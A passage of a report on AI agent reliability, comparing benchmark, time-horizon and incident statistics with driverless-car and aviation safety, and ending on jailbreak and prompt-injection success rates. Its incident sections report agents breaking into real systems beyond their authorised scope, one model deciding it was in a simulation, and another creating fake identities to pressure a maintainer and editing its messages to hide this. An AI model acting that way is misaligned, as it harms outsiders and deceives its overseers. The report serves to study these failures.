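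The size of that gap depends partly on how the score is calculated. An agent that fails the same tasks every time and reports low confidence scores well on both consistency and predictability. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a reliability of 0.70 on τ-bench for one of the oldest models in the study, although it completed only 20.5% of the tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent with 25.7% accuracy and a reliability of 0.82, and another with 79.2% accuracy and 0.84. A reliability score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean an 87% success rate, and it can't be converted to nines.

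Even poor agents score near 0.7 on reliability, so that score also has less room to rise. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most accurate one closes 76% of the gap to a perfect score on accuracy and about 52% on reliability. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

The separate scores are more useful than the average. Nearly all the models coped well with injected faults, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. The agent would therefore see an error in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the request hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

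Recent models are also better *calibrated*, meaning that they come closer to succeeding on 80% of the tasks where they report 80% confidence. Their confidence has improved much less at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence gave practically no information about whether an answer was correct. This matters for safety engineering because a system that could detect its likely failures could stop and hand over to a person.

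The safety scores improved the most. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the most compliant agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, compared with 33% for the least compliant. Its compliance rate was therefore about 99% per task, or two nines, assuming GPT-4o judged violations correctly. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

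Researchers report repeated runs in two ways. *pass@k* is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k runs, and *pass^k* is the share that it completes in all k. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs (pass@5), but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). It therefore suits a user who can pick the best of five attempts much better than one who needs every attempt to work. To have a 90% chance of completing a year of daily runs without a failure, an agent needs a success rate of 99.97% per run, or about 3.5 nines.

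Runs of the same task aren't independent, though, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent always completes the same 80% of its tasks and never completes the rest, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this agent from one that has an 80% chance on every task, although its owner could make the first agent safe by keeping it away from the tasks it can't do.

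Real agents lie in between. The Working Prototype, a newsletter, gives early results from τ-bench's retail tasks, where the best agents completed less than 50% of tasks in a single run and less than 25% in every one of eight runs. If each run had been a coin toss, they would have passed all eight on only 0.4% of tasks. Those figures are from older models and predate the cleanup of τ-bench's airline tasks.

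Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency for each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the fraction of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, which made agents look far more erratic than they were. The team corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

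The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has an outcome consistency of 0.85. By the formula, this means that two runs of the same task end differently about 9% of the time. If the agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, its expected consistency would be about 0.49. Most of its failures are therefore what safety engineers call systematic, and running the agent again will usually produce another failure.

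The remaining variation is harder to engineer around. The team set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever it could, and agents still varied from run to run. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so some of their variation comes from random word choice. Even at zero, small rounding differences on busy servers can change a word, and the effect can grow over many steps. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

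The authors list several limitations. The two benchmarks cover a small part of real work, and the team ran each with only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The choice of metrics and weights is subjective. Agents that need a nonzero temperature to perform best may be less consistent than the results suggest. The study also leaves out attacks and does not assess whether a model's goals match its user's, so an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while doing something its user never wanted.

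The benchmarks are also too small to show high reliability. If each of the 26 airline tasks counts as one independent trial, an agent that passed every run could still have a failure rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. The team had to block three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies posted online, so earlier accuracy figures for that benchmark may be too high.

The authors defend measuring reliability separately from capability against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy, which no model has reached on realistic tasks. How much reliability an agent needs also depends on who checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful coding assistant if a programmer reviews its changes, but it would make a poor unattended system.

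### How long a task can be

Benchmarks like GAIA mix short and long tasks, and agents fail much more often on long ones. METR measures this with the *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. METR usually reports the horizon at 50% success, which is the easiest to estimate, and at 80%.

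The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling a task's length is like doing two tasks in a row, so it squares the probability of success. If h is the horizon at a 50% success rate, the probability of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), and the horizon at success rate p is t = h × log₂(1/p).

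METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in early 2026, at 16 hours or more, meaning the model succeeds at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, taking h = 16 hours gives a 99% horizon of 0.0145 × 960 minutes, or about 14 minutes. For 99.9% the multiplier is 0.00144, so on this account the model would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person about 83 seconds or less. Each further nine divides the horizon by ten.

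The model can also be tested against METR's results. It predicts that the 80% horizon will be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, that gives at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but the reported 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. The gap may be wider, because a 50% horizon above 16 hours would raise the prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a smaller mismatch in 2025. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but the measured figure was 15. Ord attributed that difference to noise at the time.

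Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the chance of failure changes during a task. If k is 1, the chance is constant, and if k is below 1, failures come disproportionately early. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model and usually close to 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. So agents do better on very long tasks than the constant rate implies, but worse on short ones, where people would hope for high reliability.

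A k below 1 has at least two possible explanations. Agents that get through the opening steps may become less likely to fail at later ones, for instance because they have understood the problem. Or the tasks may differ in difficulty, each with its own constant failure rate, so that the average success rate falls more slowly than a single constant failure rate would predict. Ord pointed out this second possibility in 2025. If it is right, 2^(−t/h) could still describe an agent doing one kind of task, with a separate h for each kind.

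METR fits a single log-logistic curve to a model's results on tasks of all lengths and reads both the 50% and 80% horizons from it, rather than checking that the model passes 80% of a set of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon therefore depends on the slope of the whole curve, and failures on short tasks can lower it. The following table extends three curves to higher success rates, assuming a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The log-logistic curve also passes through the reported 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

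| Success rate | Constant chance of failure | Log-logistic | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 50 s |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 16 s | 1 s |

The two curves give fairly similar horizons at 80% success but differ by a factor of about 80 at 99.9%. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one-twentieth of the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fitted slightly better, and Ord finds the Weibull more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that the data can't show which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Deciding between them would take many short tasks with almost perfect scoring, because a benchmark with 2% of its answer keys wrong can't demonstrate 99% success for any model.

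METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A program can score each one, no other agents are involved, and resource limits are loose. Even the 50% horizon is poorly known for the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in June 2026 it cautioned that its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust.

### Actions that nobody authorised

An agent can also do damage while completing its task. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Nobody has published how many tasks these agents completed without incident, so we can't calculate from these cases how often such damage occurs.

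On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown software vulnerability and entered Hugging Face's live systems. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, or 58%, had joined the attack. Because the agents had been exchanging messages on a shared board, this was closer to one failure with 700 participants than to 700 separate failures.

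Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three incidents, spread over six runs, the model broke into a real organisation's systems. It was told to find a hidden piece of text by hacking a fictional target, and that it had no internet access. It had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

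The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year was given as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

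Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 2.1 per 100,000. If incidents are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. There would be a 2.5% chance of three or more incidents if the average were 0.62, and the same chance of three or fewer if it were 8.8. Dividing these averages by the number of runs gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Reuters reported it in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. If it came from the same runs, the estimate rises to 2.8 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.8 to 7.3.

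The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of denominator probably matters more. The 141,006 runs include all those in which the model could have got online. Probably few of them had an open connection, a fictional target that the model couldn't reach, and a real target that it could. The rate may have been far higher in runs that met all three conditions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a much higher rate in a smaller sample. In late July, its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

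In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

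Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The standard 95% interval, roughly 4% to 14%, would be misleading because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. On the day AISI disclosed the case, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had found similar cases, so the published incidents are probably not a full count.

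Per run, AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, even though both include Mythos 5. Most of that difference must come from the conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. These conditions don't explain everything, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

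AISI later repeated this kind of test in a full simulation, where the agent could not reach real targets. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulation keeps outsiders safe, but it has the same weakness as a honeypot if the model recognises it.

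None of these figures is a failure rate for deployed models. A failure rate is specific to an operational profile, meaning the conditions in which a system is used, and these models were instructed to break into computers, often with the intended route blocked. Both organisations had also switched off filters that developers normally run alongside a public model. Anthropic believes those filters would have blocked what its models did, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

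These conditions probably make the rates higher in tests than in everyday use, but nobody has measured by how much. Everyday use also has hazards that the tests lacked, such as access to private data and work that continues for weeks. Safeguards can fail too. For example, the organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### Evidence from real use

Failure rates from real use are scarce. The closest figure, given earlier, comes from Anthropic's internal platform, where a monitor blocked one agent decision in 47,000. To turn that block rate into a failure rate, Anthropic would have to publish the results of a careful human review of a random sample of blocked and unblocked decisions.

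Developers sometimes act on such evidence without publishing a rate. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. The decision suggests that OpenAI has a limit on how much unauthorised behaviour it will accept in a product, but outsiders can't tell whether that limit is one task in a hundred or one in a million.

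The table converts the main results to nines. Rows with different units or different kinds of failure can't be ranked against each other, and the results from hacking tests apply only to those tests.

| Result | What counts as a failure | Failure rate and unit of exposure | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate agent, Rabanser and colleagues | Task not completed correctly | 20% per task | 0.7 |
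| Most compliant agent, same study | Breach of a rule | about 1% per task | about 2 |
| Best early agents, τ-bench retail | At least one failure in eight runs | over 75% per set of eight runs | below 0.13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, METR | Task not completed | 50% per 16-hour task | 0.3 |
| Same model, 80% horizon | Task not completed | 20% per task of 3 h 6 min | 0.7 |
| Same model, constant-hazard extrapolation | Task not completed | 0.1% per 83-second task | 3 |
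| Anthropic's review of hacking tests | Incident of unauthorised access | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per run (0.4 to 6.2 × 10⁻⁵) | 4.7 (4.2 to 5.4) |
| AISI, all seven models | Run with an unauthorised action | 8.2% per run | 1.1 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | Run with an unauthorised action | 21% per run | 0.7 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | Run with an unauthorised action | 2.9% per run | 1.5 |
| AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra | Completed attack outside the scope | 29.2% per run | 0.5 |
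| AISI simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed attack outside the scope | 6.3% per run | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's internal platform | Decision blocked by the monitor | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per decision | 4.7 |

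## How reliable are learned systems in cars and aircraft?

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of neural networks in a life-critical role. They use neural networks to find and identify the people, vehicles and signs around them, and a bad error can kill someone within seconds. Their record is much fuller than that of language models, for which developers have published very few failure rates in real use, because U.S. regulators require driverless car operators to report crashes and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

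### From missed images to missed pedestrians

If a pedestrian is always in view of a camera that takes ten images a second, a network that misses the pedestrian in one image in a thousand makes 36 misses an hour. Most of these misses are harmless because the car's software *tracks* objects instead of acting on single images. It combines detections over time, predicts where each object should appear next, and uses the prediction when a detection is missing. At 30 miles per hour, the car moves only 1.3 metres between images.

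Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in one image in a thousand, and the tracker loses the pedestrian only after five misses in a row, which takes half a second. If the misses are independent, runs that long occur about 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour, well below the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. If each miss instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the misses come in 18 runs an hour and one run in 16 lasts for at least five images, so the tracker loses a pedestrian about once an hour. The miss rate per image is the same in both cases, so engineers can learn very little about safety from it unless they also know how the misses cluster.

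The airport-sign detector that Pai analysed has the same weakness. It confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of twelve images. If misses are independent and the network misses the sign in 10% of images, the detector overlooks only about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the safety analysis allows. But if glare spoils all twelve images of one sign in a thousand, the detector overlooks at least 100 signs in 100,000, even though the miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%. Pai uses the assumption of independence only to set targets, and wants engineers to test the finished component on realistic image sequences.

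Many causes of error last much longer than a tenth of a second. The National Academies list distance, darkness, fog and gaps in the training data, and note that networks tend to make more mistakes in uncommon situations. Networks also learn shortcuts. One trained to distinguish bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, so it would presumably have made the same mistake in every image of a dog in the snow.

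A second type of sensor helps if its failures have different causes. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, works in the dark, where cameras work poorly. But thick fog can degrade both, and the networks that process their data may both perform poorly on an object that was absent from their training data.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The perception software detected her, but the National Academies recount that it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. U.S. accident investigators found that each change of label also made the software disregard the path it had tracked so far, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The tracking was supposed to smooth out classification errors, but a run of linked errors made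 it fail.

Engineers can also program a car to be cautious when its perception is uncertain. If it can't identify something 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and look again up close. A car that does this can be much safer than expected from its raw perception error rate. However, it needs a reliable signal that something is wrong, and the detectors that look for unfamiliar objects or unsuitable conditions are often learned systems that make mistakes too.

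### Crash rates for whole vehicles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%, or 55 crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

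Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For the human benchmark, it uses police reports and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

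Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. Using the first would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

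Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution. For three serious crashes, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99% if the human benchmark is exact. Waymo's cars had about 184 injury crashes, so the interval for that reduction is narrower, at 79% to 85%. But the benchmark isn't exact, and without its correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74%. That correction matters more than chance does, but neither comes close to accounting for the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

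In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million Waymo miles driven between 2021 and 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

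The table includes rates from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. The Auto.cz rates are converted from kilometres, and the rates for serious crashes are calculated from the counts of 3 and 58.

| Comparison | What counts as a crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
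|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.68 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | about 0.011 | about 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | Crash that people typically report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The IIHS figure depends on judgment. Operators have to report even slight contact, so the researchers read the reports and decided which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 37% instead of 68%. Injury crashes need less interpretation, and the IIHS and Waymo figures for those are nearly the same.

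Waymo's staff have also published their method in a peer-reviewed paper. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars weren't significantly worse than human drivers in any type. In the company's data to March 2026, the largest gain is at intersections, with 13 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 340. The gain is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 73 against 139, probably because a driver can do little to avoid being hit by a careless driver behind.

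A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. These figures count against the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that these critics think Waymo's result mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But emergency braking prevents only about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it could explain a reduction in crashes of roughly 12%.

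Other limitations are harder to dismiss. Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for the time of day, and its cities have almost no snow. Its cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, so the record reflects both the software and the people. The record also pools many versions of the software since 2019, so a good average doesn't prove that the newest version is good. Waymo therefore uses a safety case and pre-release tests, rather than these statistics, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

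We can compare the crash rate with limits in other industries by converting it to a rate per hour. If the cars average 15 miles per hour in city traffic, they have driven for about 18 million hours, so three serious crashes give a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 170 times aviation's limit for one catastrophic failure condition, but the crash rate covers every cause, including other people's driving.

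### Too few miles to measure deaths

Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles a company would need. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) by the rule of three.

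Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that distance, 271 million miles, but they don't meet the test because they have been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died. Nobody blamed the taxi, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national average is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets.

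Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 11 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. At Waymo's current pace of some 50 million miles a quarter, that would take more than 50 years. A larger improvement would take much less time to show. At the national rate, a billion miles of human driving would result in about 11 deaths. If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by 80%, they would probably have two or three in that distance, few enough to rule out a death rate as high as that of human drivers. They could reach a billion miles in less than four years.

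So far, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but are weaker evidence than road data, because Waymo ran the simulations itself and simulated drivers may not react as real ones would.

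### One flaw in every car

Cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, so they share its flaws. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In December it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin had recorded around 20 such violations, some after Waymo updated the software to prevent them. NHTSA investigated, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

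These failures are systematic, so cars across the fleet repeat them around similar barriers or buses. Because the cars share software, a company can also correct them all with one update, provided that the update works. The problem may not show up in injury statistics until a crash occurs. In Infobae's report, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases.

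One event can also affect many cars at the same time and overwhelm a backup that works for a single car. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars often sent requests to remote staff for confirmation that they could proceed. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars blocked intersections.

### How reliable are people?

It is easy to underestimate how reliable human drivers are. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one death per 100 million miles means one fatal decision in ten billion, or ten nines of reliability per decision. Airline crews are similar. If a crew has 100 chances per flight to cause a crash, the earlier figure of 0.11 fatality risk per million flights means a risk of about 10⁻⁹ per chance. Machine-learning benchmarks usually measure average performance, but safe driving and flying depend on almost never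 making a terrible mistake. By this reasoning, a network with 99.9% accuracy is millions of times less reliable than a person.

Specialists in human reliability assume much higher error rates. SPAR-H, a method for analysing human error in nuclear power plants, starts with an error probability of 1 in 1,000 for an action and 1 in 100 for a diagnosis. Analysts then adjust these for stress, training, time pressure and other conditions. At 1 in 1,000, a crew that performs 100 actions per flight would make about one error every ten flights.

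The two sets of numbers are compatible because the nuclear figures measure the chance that someone makes an error, while the driving figure measures the chance that an error kills someone. An error may not be fatal because other drivers brake, wide lanes leave room for poor steering, or warning systems and checklists catch the mistake. Airliners also carry a second pilot.

The crash data give a rough idea of how much this protection contributes. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four reportable crashes per million miles, some 370 times the national death rate per mile. The comparison is loose, since the study covers four cities and counts vehicles rather than deaths, but it suggests that about two and a half of the ten nines exist because most crashes don't kill anyone. That has more to do with seat belts, airbags and moderate speeds than with good decisions.

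The same arithmetic gives Waymo one serious crash per nine billion decisions. Much of that reliability comes from the rest of the car, the remote staff and other road users, so we can't infer that its neural networks make only one error in nine billion decisions. People depend on such help too, so it would be unfair to demand ten nines from a network alone. Engineers can add safeguards around networks, as they have around pilots. How much these safeguards can achieve depends on whether they and the network fail for different reasons.

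People seem to have an advantage in unfamiliar situations. The National Academies describe a drone that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the course slightly, the human champions won easily.

The average driver is also a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, makes the same point about his institute's results. Waymo has compared its collision avoidance with a model of a sober driver who always watches the road. It can't compare its crash rate with that of real drivers like this, because nobody records how many miles they drive. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in these cities, but much weaker evidence that they injure fewer than careful drivers do.

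### Learned functions in aircraft

Aviation has no comparable fleet, though engineers have tested neural networks in flight. In 2020 Airbus completed a project in which an airliner taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of cameras and image recognition. In 2023 the U.S. military let learned software fly a modified F-16 in mock combat against a human pilot, with safety pilots aboard. Both were closely supervised demonstrations. Regulators do not appear to have approved any learned system for a passenger-aircraft function whose failure would be catastrophic.

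Pai's sign detector, which only backs up the pilots, is a more typical first step. He calculates that engineers would need at least 26,000 independent images to be 99.9% sure that the network's measured error rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate. Collecting that many is feasible, but by the same formula, narrowing the margin to 0.012 percentage points would take about 260 million images, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision.

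In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for two levels of machine learning. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work with them as part of a team. The guidance does not cover more autonomous systems. It proposes linking the numerical safety limits for aircraft to the learned model's performance. But Pai says it doesn't explain how to derive a valid requirement for the model from such a limit, so he developed his own method.

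EASA followed the guidance with a formal regulatory proposal in November 2025. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer that follows it still has to persuade the agency to approve the particular aircraft system. Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying learned systems. Regulators sit on the committees, and some of Pai's work has informed the draft, but the standard was still unpublished when he wrote in 2025.

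Differences in regulation help explain why neural networks reached public roads before they reached airliner controls. The National Academies report that the FAA generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. They want regulators to rely less on investigating accidents and more on requiring manufacturers to demonstrate safety before wide use. That would make the regulation of cars more like that of aircraft, but it would also delay systems that may already prevent injuries. Waymo cites RAND simulations in which deploying self-driving cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones.

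### How large is the gap?

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards". They say training rewards a low average error rate, so a network can do well by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and nobody can guarantee consistent performance in all the conditions where the system has to work. They also judge that existing government guidance, despite progress, is inadequate for safety-critical systems. They don't estimate how far current components fall short of the required reliability.

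This verdict on components is compatible with Waymo's crash record, which covers whole vehicles on particular streets. A vehicle can be safer than an average driver even if one of its networks makes frequent errors. But the school-bus recall is an example of what worries the National Academies, which is poor performance in a specific situation despite a good average.

Their remedy is to divide a system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in the rain. Engineers would set an error limit for each scenario, strictest where an error would do the most harm, and collect enough training data to meet it. A separate team would then gather its own test data and check the results for each scenario, so that a good average could not hide a dangerous weakness in any scenario on the list.

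The list may be incomplete. Roads constantly present new objects and situations, so the National Academies also want cars to detect when something is unfamiliar. Engineers can test such a detector by withholding some kinds of objects from training and checking whether it flags them. The resulting error rate is valid only if the withheld objects resemble the unfamiliar things the car will meet on the road, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment.

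## Why do jailbreaks keep working, and how often?

People who attack a language model adjust their prompts until it fails, whereas a natural hazard like fog, which may blind a driverless car's cameras, doesn't adapt to the system. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. A *universal jailbreak* works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so an attacker can use it for many questions. *Prompt injection* is a related attack on AI agents, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or an email. An agent that reads them while working for someone else may follow them.

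### Rare in ordinary use, reliable under attack

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a sample of earlier ChatGPT conversations. Based on this sample, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break OpenAI's rules on harassment. That is about four nines of reliability per reply, not counting the filters that run alongside the model.

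The forecast applies to people who use ChatGPT much as they did before. An input that causes a failure barely affects the forecast if almost nobody types it. But an attacker who finds that input can type it every time, so the model may fail close to 100% of the time for them, even if it rarely fails for everyone else.

For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of replies from GPT-5.5, its previous model, might break the harassment rules in ordinary conversations (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). It also disclosed that experts at AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them. Harassment and hacking are different categories, so the two results don't measure the same safeguard. Still, the low rate in ordinary conversations clearly did not indicate that such a jailbreak was possible.

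Attackers can also retry. In 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people aimed 1.8 million prompt injections at 22 AI agents. Just over 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 97% chance in a hundred. The real results were similar, with nearly all the agents breaking most of the competition's rules within 10 to 100 attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known prompt injections. That kind of test can catch old weaknesses that return, but it doesn't measure how long a person would take to find a new one.

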